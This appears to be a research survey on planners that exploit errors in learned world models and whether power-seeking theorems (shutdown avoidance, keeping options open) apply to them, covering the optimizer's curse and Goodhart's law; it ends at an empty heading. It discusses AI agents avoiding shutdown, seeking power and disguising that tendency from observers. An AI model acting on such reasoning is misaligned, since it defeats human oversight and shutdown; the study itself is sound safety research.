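# Planners That Exploit Errors in Learned World Models, and Whether They Still Seek Real Power

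## Planning with a learned model, and the question about power

Model-based reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to decide what to do. The predictor is called a learned model, or world model. Engineers use these models to make robots push and grasp objects, to train agents that play video games, and to plan movements directly from camera images.

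Learned models are never exact, and a planner that searches one for the best plan often finds a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong. Separate theoretical work on agents that act optimally in a known environment has found that, in many environments, most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. This result does not directly apply to planners with learned models, because the agents in that theory have no model errors to exploit. How incorrect dynamics affect a planner's tendency to seek power is an open question.

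### Markov decision processes and learned models

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, d₀, R, γ), where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent starts in a state drawn from d₀, and the reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now if γ = 0.9, and about nine tenths if γ = 0.99.

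A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, whose return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . The value J(π) is the expected return, and an optimal policy maximizes it. J depends on T as well as R, so an agent with a fixed goal may need a very different policy if its actions lead to different states.

In most practical problems nobody can write T down, so the program records transitions from the environment and fits a function T̂ to them. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) use a neural network that predicts the change in state, trained to minimise the squared error of the predicted next state, averaged over the recorded transitions. Minimising this average does not directly constrain what T̂ predicts for states and actions missing from the data. Kurutach and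 colleagues assume that the reward function is known, so all the model's error is in the dynamics. Other systems learn to predict reward too. Many recent models work on images. They encode each camera frame as a vector of features, the latent state, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image.

A program can use T̂ to search, each time it must choose an action, for a sequence of actions with a high predicted return. The search usually runs inside a loop called model predictive control. As *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) describes it, the program executes the first action of the best sequence, discards the rest, and searches again from the state it actually reached.

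The other main use is to train a policy on imagined experience. In the basic loop that Kurutach and colleagues analyse, the program runs its current policy in the real environment, adds the new transitions to the dataset and refits T̂. It then generates fictitious trajectories from T̂ and updates the policy on them. When the predicted return stops improving, it goes back to the real environment for more data. Here, "planner" covers both uses, because both look for whatever scores highest under T̂.

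### The cross-entropy method

Much of the experimental evidence comes from work with the cross-entropy method, a search procedure. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, three world models built on visual features, usually plan with it. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) gives the following version of the method.

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, over whole action sequences a = (a₀, …, a_{H−1}), where H is the number of steps to plan.
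2. Draw N sequences from the distribution.
3. Run each sequence through the learned model and compute its cost, ½‖z_H(a) − z*‖². Here z_H(a) is the predicted final latent state and z* is the latent state of the goal.
4. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites.
5. Reset μ and Σ to the mean and covariance of the elites, and go back to step 2.

Minimizing cost here is equivalent to maximizing return, where the reward is in effect minus the distance from the goal at the end of the plan. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, run the procedure for 30 rounds with N = 300 and K = 30, evaluating 9,000 imagined futures per plan, and take the mean of the last distribution as the plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, use the same number of evaluations but keep only ten elites per round.

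None of these five steps uses the real environment. Step 4 keeps a sequence because its predicted cost is low, but the method cannot distinguish whether that is because the sequence is good or because T̂ underestimates its cost.

### Model exploitation

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes model exploitation as occurring when the model is imperfect in some parts of the state space and the optimisation finds the parts where the model is too optimistic. A planner exploits its model when it picks a plan that scores higher than some alternative in the model but lower in the real environment. The formal definition, given later, compares pairs of policies.

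Tian and colleagues found that more search can produce worse plans. In their Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms and reach a place shown in a goal image. They planned with DINO-WM on 148 problems and executed the current plan after every round of the search. The plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. In one example, the plan reached the goal after 10 rounds, but by round 30 the search had replaced it with a plan that ended on the wrong side of the wall, while the model still predicted arrival. They could compare a working plan with the failing plan that replaced it on 61 Wall problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost in all 61.

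A plan can fail without exploitation if the search never tries a good action sequence that the model would have scored well. To separate the two cases, Jia and colleagues used the planner's own cost to score known solutions. In 17 of 20 failures on development tasks from PushT, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, the known solution scored better than all 900 recorded candidates, so the search had missed it. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the candidates the search had found. In one of these tasks, the model predicted that the chosen actions would open a door, but the door stayed half open. Only the Metaworld pattern is exploitation. The distinction will also matter for power, since an agent may miss a state with many options merely because it searched badly.

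The observation is older than the name. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, wanted to move a simulated cart quickly along a track without dropping the pole balanced on it. He fitted a model to 50 data points and computed the best policy as if the model were correct. The policy succeeded when the cart started 12 units from the target but crashed from further away, because the best path according to the model strayed far from the data. A cautious version, which weighted the possible outcomes by the model's uncertainty, moved the cart to the target from 17 units away without dropping the pole. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which sketches the history of the term, cites Schneider for an early use of "exploit". But Schneider's title uses the word to mean making good use of uncertainty estimates, not a planner profiting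 from a model's mistakes.

By 2011 the common term was "model bias". Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, use it for the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. They point out that when a long-term prediction goes beyond the training data, an ordinary fitted function gives essentially arbitrary output with full confidence. An arbitrary prediction can be too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic, so model bias alone does not explain why plans so regularly do worse than the model predicted.

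Kurutach and colleagues argue that policy optimisation steers towards regions where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate, so that the model's errors make the policy look better than it is. They add that standard protections against overfitting, such as regularisation and cross-validation, are not enough. Those methods help keep the model accurate on states like the ones in the data, but the optimiser moves away from those states.

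In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a small policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game. Monsters throw fireballs at the player, and the reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. In early runs, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

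Ha and Schmidhuber could also adjust how random the model's predictions were. At the least random setting, the model's monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. Policies trained there survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 survived by an agent acting at random. Policies trained at a much more random setting, where errors were harder to exploit, averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the term "model exploitation" became established only after this work and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues.

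The fireball agent tried to survive but failed because of its learned model. Survival was the reward in that game, so the case cannot show whether a planner with some other goal would seek survival as a means to that goal, which is what the theory of power-seeking is about.

### Power, and three hypotheses

In this theory, power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes. An agent seeks power when it chooses actions that keep many outcomes possible, for instance by holding on to resources or staying switched on. Shutdown is the extreme case of losing power because it removes all of the agent's options.

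An agent can seek power even if its goal doesn't mention power. Suppose an agent stands at a fork with no way back. The left path leads to a hall that opens onto three rooms, and the right path leads to one room. The agent cares only about which room it ends up in, and its goal is random, so each of the four rooms is equally likely to be its favourite. For three goals out of four, it goes left. It values the hall only because the hall leads to more rooms. A measure called POWER quantifies this difference by averaging the best return available from a state over many possible reward functions.

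The number of rooms behind the hall depends on the environment's true dynamics, T, but a planner chooses its route using the learned model, T̂. We therefore need to distinguish real power, which is POWER computed with T, from modelled power, which is POWER computed with T̂. An error in T̂ can make the two differ, and there are three hypotheses about what happens when they do.

*Displace* is the hypothesis that exploiting an error leads the planner away from states of high real power that it would otherwise have chosen. At the fork, T̂ might wrongly predict that the right-hand path leads to the agent's favourite room, when that room is really off the hall. The agent would then go right. To show displacement, an experimenter would run the same planner with the same goal twice, once with T̂ and once with accurate dynamics, and find that the run with accurate dynamics reaches a state with more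 real power. Showing only that the agent ends up with few options is not enough, because its goal may have favoured that place anyway.

*Disguise* is the hypothesis that the planner's tendency to seek power is intact but doesn't show in its behaviour until the model is corrected. The evidence for it would be a change in behaviour after the correction, with the same goal and search procedure. For example, the agent that went right now goes left, or an agent that used to accept shutdown starts to avoid it. If the corrected planner still makes no move towards real options, that counts against disguise.

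A planner can show both displacement and disguise. Displacement concerns where the agent ends up under the wrong model, and disguise concerns what it would do under a better one. If a modelling error leads the agent to shut itself down irreversibly, only displacement applies, because the agent has no later behaviour to reveal. Disguise also carries a different practical risk, since someone who watched the planner only before its model was corrected would judge it harmless.

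The *imitate* hypothesis is that the planner seeks states with many options in the model but few in reality, for the same reason that the theorems give. Suppose T̂ predicts ten further rooms behind the single room on the right. These rooms are nonexistent options, which the model predicts the agent can reach but the environment does not allow. Most random goals would now send the agent right. To test the hypothesis, we can hold the wrong model fixed and vary the goal. The hypothesis predicts that most goals lead to the same region of nonexistent options. If each goal instead leads the planner to a different error that inflates that goal's return, the planner is exploiting its model without imitating power-seeking.

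No single kind of evidence answers the question about power. Theorems about power concern optimal policies and take the dynamics as given, while Tian and colleagues and Jia and colleagues judge planners by whether they complete a task, so their results don't show how many options the agent kept. The theory of power comes first, then the theory of exploitation, with a small MDP in which one can calculate both. Arguments about what a more advanced planner would do with its model's errors follow, then experiments on planners with learned dynamics, and finally observations of power-seeking in trained agents.

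## What the power-seeking theorems prove, and about which environment

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned the intuition about the fork into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent acts in a finite MDP, sees the whole state at every step and follows an optimal policy. They hold the dynamics fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. The theorems show what an environment gives an agent reason to do, but they don't establish what a program trained there would learn.

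### Options as visit distributions

The running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down. Shutdown, written ∅, is a terminal state, where every action leads back to ∅. Once the agent goes left or right, it can't leave that side. Going left takes it to an entry state L, and from there to L1 or L2. It can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it has to move to L1. Going right takes it to an entry state R, and from there to R1 or R2. It can stay in either of these or move between them.

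A policy's visit distribution records how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted:

f(γ) = e_{s₀} + γe_{s₁} + γ²e_{s₂} + …

Here e_s is a vector with a 1 in the entry for state s and 0 everywhere else. (In a random environment, each term is an expectation.) An agent that starts in L1 and stays there has the visit distribution e_{L1}/(1 − γ). One that alternates between L1 and L2 has (e_{L1} + γe_{L2})/(1 − γ²). If r is the vector of rewards, one number per state, the value of the policy is the dot product f · r. The set F(s) of all visit distributions available from s therefore contains everything about s that can affect the value an agent can achieve from there, whatever the rewards, and it formalizes "the agent's options". By this definition, the agent has one option at ∅, two at L1, and three at R1, where it can stay, alternate between R1 and R2, or move to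 R2 and stay there.

The theorems ignore visit distributions that are not strictly best for any goal, which Turner and colleagues call dominated. Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated because the agent would do at least as well by staying in whichever of the two has the higher reward. Alternating between L1 and L2 is not dominated, because when L2 has the highest reward, the agent has no other way to return to it.

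### POWER

Let V*_R(s, γ) be the value of the best policy from state s when the reward function is R. Averaging it over a distribution D of reward functions gives a rough measure of how well the agent could do from s, whatever it turned out to want. POWER is this average with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from D.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

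Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in ∅ gets the same reward at every step, so its POWER is the mean of one draw, 1/2. An agent in R1 can settle in the better of two states, so its POWER is the expected maximum of two draws, 2/3. POWER at L1 is between these values, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step. It equals (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 for γ = 0.9.

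Information-theoretic empowerment is an older and simpler measure. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of observable states the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. They also construct examples in which empowerment has the same value in a state where the agent can choose an earlier and a later reward independently as in a state where one choice fixes both.

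POWER also changes little across steps that the agent can undo. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So for a patient agent, large differences in POWER come from steps it cannot undo, as at the fork.

R1 does not have more POWER than ∅ under every D. If D assigns, with certainty, a reward of 1 to ∅ and 0 to every other state, ∅ has the highest POWER. The theorems hold for "most" D, where "most" has a special meaning.

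### "Most" as a count of permutations

Turner and colleagues define the orbit of a reward function as the set of all reward functions one can produce by shuffling which states get which rewards. They define the orbit of a distribution over reward functions in the same way. In their sense, a statement holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as its opposite is. Members for which the two sides tie count for neither.

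For example, suppose the agent in the two-room environment maximises its long-run average reward, and one state has a reward of 1, another 0.75 and the other six 0. There are 56 ways to place the two rewards. Going right is best in 22 of them, going left in 17 and shutting down in 11. All three choices tie in the remaining six, because both rewards are on the start or entry states, where the agent cannot stay. Going left is best less often than going right because the agent can spend at most half its time in L2.

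The general proof works without such a tally, by pairing each state on the left with a counterpart on the right (L with R, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2). Every route through the left room has a matching route through the right room, which also has extra routes. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping the rewards of paired states makes right strictly better. After the swap, the best route on the right is worth at least as much as the best route on the left was before. The best route on the left is worth no more than the best route on the right was before, because each left route now has the reward its matching right route had. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

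Proposition 6.9 of the paper gives the general version of the result that keeping options open tends to be optimal and tends to seek power. It assumes that the visit distributions available after action *a* contain a copy of those available after action *a′*, meaning the same set with some pairs of states swapped. It also assumes that the agent can reach the states that follow these actions only by taking one of the two actions now. Then *a* is optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as *a′*, whatever the discount factor. If the agent also cannot return to its present state after *a′*, then *a* leads to at least as much POWER as *a′* for most distributions.

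"At least as many" allows a tie. If one state has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and γ is below 1, three of the eight possible placements of the reward favour left and three favour right. In some orbits, more reward functions favour right than left, but only because staying in R2 has no counterpart on the left.

If D is symmetric across states, as it is when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, permuting the states leaves D unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The proposition's claim about "most" members of the orbit then reduces to a comparison of probabilities under D itself. An experimenter who assigns rewards in this way can therefore read the proposition as a prediction about how often agents will go right.

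### Shutdown, and when seeking power is a detour

Exact copies are hard to find outside small examples, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They prove more about agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case γ = 1. This average depends only on the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, so reward collected on the way to where it ends up does not count. These shares form a recurrent state distribution. Staying in R1 for ever gives one such distribution, and splitting the time evenly between L1 and L2 gives another.

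By Theorem 6.13, if one set of recurrent state distributions contains a copy of another, average-optimal policies end up in the larger set for at least as many members of each orbit as in the smaller set. The theorem requires that the two sets share no states with any other distribution that could be strictly best for some goal. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where the agent can stay. If the agent could also settle somewhere else, for most reward functions an average-optimal policy does not settle in that state.

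An agent may still pass through such a state. A robot that could idle at the centre of a room will tend not to stay there for ever, but it may well cross the centre on its way elsewhere. An agent cannot leave shutdown, which is a terminal state, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether if it aims to end up anywhere else. In the count of 56 above, 39 placements lead the agent into one of the rooms and 11 into shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost can end the game at once, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. So most reward functions make it average-optimal to avoid the ghost, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

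The result for γ = 1 does not automatically carry over to agents that discount the future slightly. POWER varies continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is slightly lower. But Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether the result about optimality also holds there.

An action can also lead to higher POWER without being optimal for most goals. In an example from the paper's appendix, an agent that goes north can still reach any of three end states, while one that goes northeast can reach only two of them. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the state to the north has POWER 3/4 and the state to the northeast has 2/3. Yet north is optimal with probability 1/3 and northeast with probability 2/3, because for most goals the best end state is one that northeast also reaches, and going north is only a detour. POWER is an average over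 goals, so large gains for a few goals can raise it without changing which action is optimal for most.

The two do agree at a fork whose branches lead to separate sets of end states, one containing a copy of the other, which is why such forks are useful test cases. Elsewhere, even an agent with a perfect model would sometimes choose the state with less POWER, so a test for displacement needs the run with accurate dynamics for comparison.

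### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the swapping argument depends on whether changing the agent's goal changes what the agent does, not on whether the agent is optimal. The theory can therefore apply to trained agents, few of which are optimal.

They simplify Pac-Man to three outcomes: death by ghost, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways.

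| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two rows and survival in four. For each utility function that favours death, swapping death with either the cherry or the apple gives one that favours that fruit.

Turner and Tadepalli replace the utility function with any adjustable parameter θ, and maximisation with any procedure that chooses an outcome from set A or set B with some probability given θ. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n permutations that each turn every θ favouring A into one favouring B, with all the results distinct. If k members of an orbit favour A, the permutations produce nk different members that favour B, so at least n times as many members favour B as favour A. The earlier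 theorem guaranteed only that at least as many members would favour the larger set as the smaller one. If shutdown competes with a thousand similar end states, at least a thousand times as many members of each orbit favour survival as favour shutdown.

Many procedures are retargetable, including every rule that considers only the expected utility of outcomes, provided B contains enough copies of A. An agent that picks the worst outcome is as retargetable as one that picks the best. An agent that picks an outcome at random and then steers towards it also qualifies trivially, since most outcomes require staying alive. This differs from picking actions at random, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to turning a steering wheel at random, as opposed to driving to a randomly chosen destination. A procedure that chooses death whatever its parameter is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply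 to it.

The result of the counting argument also depends on what the goal rewards. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the agent will die unless it climbs down. If rewards depend on the first action itself, at least four times as many permutations favour some other, fatal action as favour climbing down. If rewards depend on where the agent ends up much later, most permutations favour climbing down, so the agent survives.

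Turner and Tadepalli use the game to argue that retargetability increases with ability. Suppose a training procedure rewards the agent for the items it holds at the end. DQN, an influential learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. It never collects the rewards outside that room, so changing them can't make it leave. Now consider an algorithm that can explore the next three rooms. If it stays in the first room because the key there earns more than a sword elsewhere, swapping the two rewards will make it go and get the sword. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that is much better at finding distant places and returning to them, should be more retargetable still, and they expect the same of strong planning algorithms. They base these conclusions on reasoning about the algorithms, some of it only semi-formal, and did not test them by training agents under permuted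 rewards.

DQN's failure resembles one kind of model error. Its behaviour doesn't depend on rooms it has never found, just as a planner ignores options missing from T̂. The argument does not cover the opposite case, in which an agent acts as if there were rooms that do not exist.

### From a count to a forecast

The theorems give every reward function in an orbit equal weight, but AI designers do not choose goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They argue that trying may not be enough, because it may be hard to specify a reward function in the orbit that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

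In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes two readings of "most" and thinks that much more argument is necessary. If "most" is a claim about how one particular agent will behave, the shuffled goals are irrelevant, because an agent acts on the goals it has. It might instead be a claim about how easily the agent could have ended up with different goals, which requires showing that training could easily have produced the shuffled ones.

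Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example in the two-room environment. An agent values shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2 each, R1 and R2 at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. If the values of shutdown and R2 were swapped, it would go right. Most permutations favour one of the rooms, but it does not follow that the agent was lucky to get values that favour shutdown. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could list any number of crimes against her, so most permutations of this person's values would rank a crime highest, but the length of the list does not make the crimes any more likely.

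This seems right as an objection to using the count as a forecast. A forecast needs a probability distribution over the goals that training actually produces, and the theorems do not supply one. Turner and Tadepalli partly fill this gap by speculating that different reward functions would instil different internal goals in a capable agent, which would make the training process itself retargetable. But a forecast would still require knowing how training errors are distributed, and whether they resemble permutations at all. The theorems are still useful where the goals really are random, as they can be in an experiment, or where every goal in a plausible range leads to the same region.

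Thorstad also questions how far the conclusion reaches. He distinguishes the claims that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that he has plenty of uses for money but does not rob banks to get it. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering people might itself close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The weaker claims are enough for studying how model errors affect power-seeking, because one can ask whether an error changes an agent's tendency to keep its options open without assuming that the tendency would end in catastrophe.

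### Which environment the theorems describe

The theorems take the states, actions and transition function as given, and the number of reward functions for which seeking power is optimal depends on all three. If Pac-Man's "game over" were a million states instead of one, most reward functions would assign the highest reward to one of those million, and dying would usually be optimal. So the conclusion can seem to depend on how someone chose to represent the environment.

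*MDPs are not subjective*, a post by Turner, argues that an agent's MDP is a matter of fact. Engineers fix the state and action encodings when they decide what the agent observes and what its outputs control, and the real dynamics determine the rest. The encoding for Pac-Man does not distinguish a huge number of game-over states, but Turner accepts that if it did, optimal policies would tend to die at once.

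The post responds to a reader's harder case, in which a student keeps a blog of everything they do, nobody reads it, and the state includes the blog. No two histories lead to the same state, and the diagram becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. If rewards are independent across states, adding this useless record makes POWER the same everywhere.

In the discussion that followed, the same reader asked about a sales chatbot whose state is the text so far, and which can go on writing even after the customer has left. The possible texts form a regular tree, so no message gives the bot more power than any other. The reader argued that a capable enough bot would still have reason to manipulate the customer, get control of computers and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that the reader had switched environments. In the text-only process, nothing that happens in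 the world can affect the bot's ability to write, so most goals defined on that process favour no particular kind of message. If the dynamics also include the bot's effects on the world and the chance that someone turns it off, the states no longer form a regular tree.

The reader then put the position of every atom into the state. If those positions reveal everything the bot has ever written, the environment is a tree again, yet a bot rewarded with the customer's money would still seem to have reason to take over computers. Turner agreed about POWER but disagreed about what followed. When the state includes a complete record of actions, most reward functions reward odd sequences of actions for their own sake, so they share no common tendency. People would not give an agent goals like that, and Turner still expected the goals they would give it to produce power-seeking. This answer is reasonable,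 but it depends on an assumption about which goals are realistic, and the permutation count was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

For a planner with a learned model, the theorems could apply to either of two transition functions, T for the real environment or T̂ for the learned model. In the discussion, Turner explained that "model" in the post meant the dynamics of the environment, not the agent's own world model. That reading fits an agent that has learned to act optimally in the real environment, but it does not obviously fit a planner, which compares futures predicted by T̂. If T̂ predicts only the next message, those futures contain no shutdown for the planner to avoid, even if people can switch it off.

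Turner later moved towards the other reading. A critic had argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex, so we can learn little from facts about it about the systems people actually train. Turner first defended optimal policies as a simplified case to understand before the realistic ones, but later called it a serious error not to have listened. In Turner's revised view, the theorems are informative about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", but not very informative about the policy that would earn the most reward. An agent's planning ontology is the set of things it represents when it plans. Turner and Tadepalli had already suggested something similar when they wrote of advanced agents pursuing internal goals over their own "model of the environment".

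If the theorems apply to the learned model T̂ that a planner searches, the options counted are those in T̂, and the theorems describe a tendency to seek power within that model. Whether this tendency also leads to real power depends on how well T̂ matches the real dynamics T in the regions that contain those options. Irregular errors in T̂ may also break the exact symmetries that the proofs use. Turner and colleagues note the same problem for irregular randomness in real environments.

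A version of POWER for agents that know only part of the dynamics replaces the best possible policy with the best policy the agent knows. In one example, an agent chooses between a left branch with two end states and a right branch with three, but two of the end states on the right each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). The agent explores at random and in practice never finds those two. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the left branch is worth 2/3 to this agent and the right branch 1/2, though the right branch would be worth 3/4 to an agent that knew everything. By the revised measure, the agent with partial knowledge seeks power by going left, away from the state with more real power.

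The measure still evaluates the agent's policy with the true transition function. The score falls if the agent overlooks a real option, but it does not rise if the agent believes in one that does not exist. The measure therefore describes what a misinformed agent can actually achieve, which may be quite different from where its plans will lead it.

Thorstad's Dreamland example shows how large the difference could be. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states where the agent can move around freely, counting sheep, but which it can never leave. If the network is big enough to contain a copy of each room, the theorem makes entering Dreamland optimal for most reward functions. Thorstad argues that either agents would enter, so people could remove the threat by teaching them about Dreamland, or agents would see that its states are all much alike and value them alike,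 in which case counting states was a poor guide. Turner's remarks about Pac-Man suggest the first answer for goals spread evenly over states. The second seems more plausible for the goals that designers actually choose, since few people would build a machine that valued some of these nearly identical states more than others.

Thorstad's Dreamland is a real place that agents can reach. But if the theorems apply to the planner's own model, the argument would work equally well for a Dreamland that existed only in T̂. For most goals spread evenly over the model's states, the planner would try to enter this Dreamland, and the result would depend on where its actions led in the real environment.

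## Why optimising in a wrong model selects its errors

A planner that compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted return tends to choose a plan whose return the model overestimates, even if the model is not optimistic on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

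### The optimiser's curse

Let μᵢ be the true return of plan i and Vᵢ the return that the model predicts. Suppose the predictions are unbiased, so that Vᵢ equals μᵢ on average over the datasets that might have gone into the model. The planner picks plan i*, which has the highest prediction, while plan j is truly the best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the planner should expect disappointment:

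V_{i*} − μ_{i*} ≥ V_{i*} − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j

The first step holds because no plan is truly better than j, and the second because no plan has a higher prediction than i*. The last expression is zero on average, since the predictions are unbiased and j does not depend on them. The planner's overestimate is therefore at least zero on average, and above zero if errors ever lead the planner to choose a plan other than j.

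Suppose n plans have the same true return μ, and the model's predictions of their returns have independent, zero-mean, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The highest prediction is below v only if all n predictions are, which has probability F(v)ⁿ, where F is the cumulative distribution function of a single prediction. On average, the highest prediction therefore exceeds μ by 0.56σ for two plans, about 1.5σ for 10, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000.

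Equal true returns are the extreme case. Smith and Winkler also considered three plans with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, and errors with a standard deviation of 1. At Δ = 1, the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. At Δ = 3, it picks the best plan 98% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07. These overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because the original paper understated them.

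A plan with an inflated prediction can still be a good choice. If all the plans are equally good, the planner loses nothing whichever one it picks. It can lose a lot when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a familiar plan is worth exactly 1, while its predictions for ten unfamiliar plans, all worth 0, have independent errors of standard deviation 1. The chance that at least one of the ten has a prediction above 1 is 82%, so the planner usually picks a worthless plan over the good one. This often happens with learned models, because their errors tend to be largest far from the training data.

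To remedy this, Smith and Winkler treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with a prior estimate. In the example, suppose that before consulting the model we expected unfamiliar plans to be worth 0, give or take 1. Bayes' rule then halves the model's prediction for each unfamiliar plan, and the planner makes the mistake only 21% of the time. But as Ben-Haim points out, someone has to supply the prior probabilities.

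Making the model more accurate on its own data does not remove the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a program that assigns refugees to cities to help them find work, in which no assignment policy can do better than random assignment. Standard methods, which choose a policy and then evaluate it with an estimated model, still reported gains of about 60%.

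Some researchers try to avoid this bias by fitting one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues show that this can fail too, even if the models are accurate and well calibrated and the data come from random assignment. Fitting methods that guard against overfitting introduce a small bias of their own, which may be negligible on the historical data but large on the cases a new policy produces. A second world model of the same type is therefore not a reliable check on a plan.

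### Correlated and heavy-tailed errors

If one model makes all the predictions, its errors for different plans are not independent. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good plans, where the model is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the model overrates at least one plan three times out of four, so it overrates the plan it ranks highest by half that amount on average. If the two errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero.

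The same reasoning applies to normally distributed errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error has one part shared by all plans and one part specific to its plan. The shared part doesn't affect which plan the planner picks, so the expected overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, the overestimate for 100 plans is 1.25σ instead of 2.5σ. The 9,000 sequences in Tian and colleagues' search would give about 3.8σ if their errors were independent, but the true figure is probably much lower because later rounds sample sequences close to earlier ones.

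How the errors are correlated across plans also affects where the planner goes. Suppose a fork leads to 10 plans on the left and 100 on the right, all equally good for the agent's goal. If the errors are independent and equally large, every plan is equally likely to have the highest prediction, so the planner goes right ten times out of eleven. Random errors then make the planner more likely to choose the branch with more plans in the model, much as the permutation count does. This would look like power-seeking, but it would lead to real power only if the extra plans worked in the environment. If plans on the same branch share most of their error, their number matters much less, and the planner tends to choose a branch that the model overrates as a whole.

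The effect of extra search depends on how common very large errors are. If true returns and errors are independent and normal with the same spread, a plan whose predicted return is *m* above average has a true return *m*/2 above average in expectation, so more search still finds better plans. Now suppose true returns are normal but errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Extreme predictions then almost always come from extreme errors, and with enough search the expected true return of the chosen plan falls back towards the average.

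El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimising a measure too far merely fails to help the real goal or harms it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming that the errors are independent of the goal. More search should help when errors are independent, normal and of equal size, so such errors would not explain why Tian and colleagues' success rate halved as their search continued.

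### Which Goodhart failures a learned model produces

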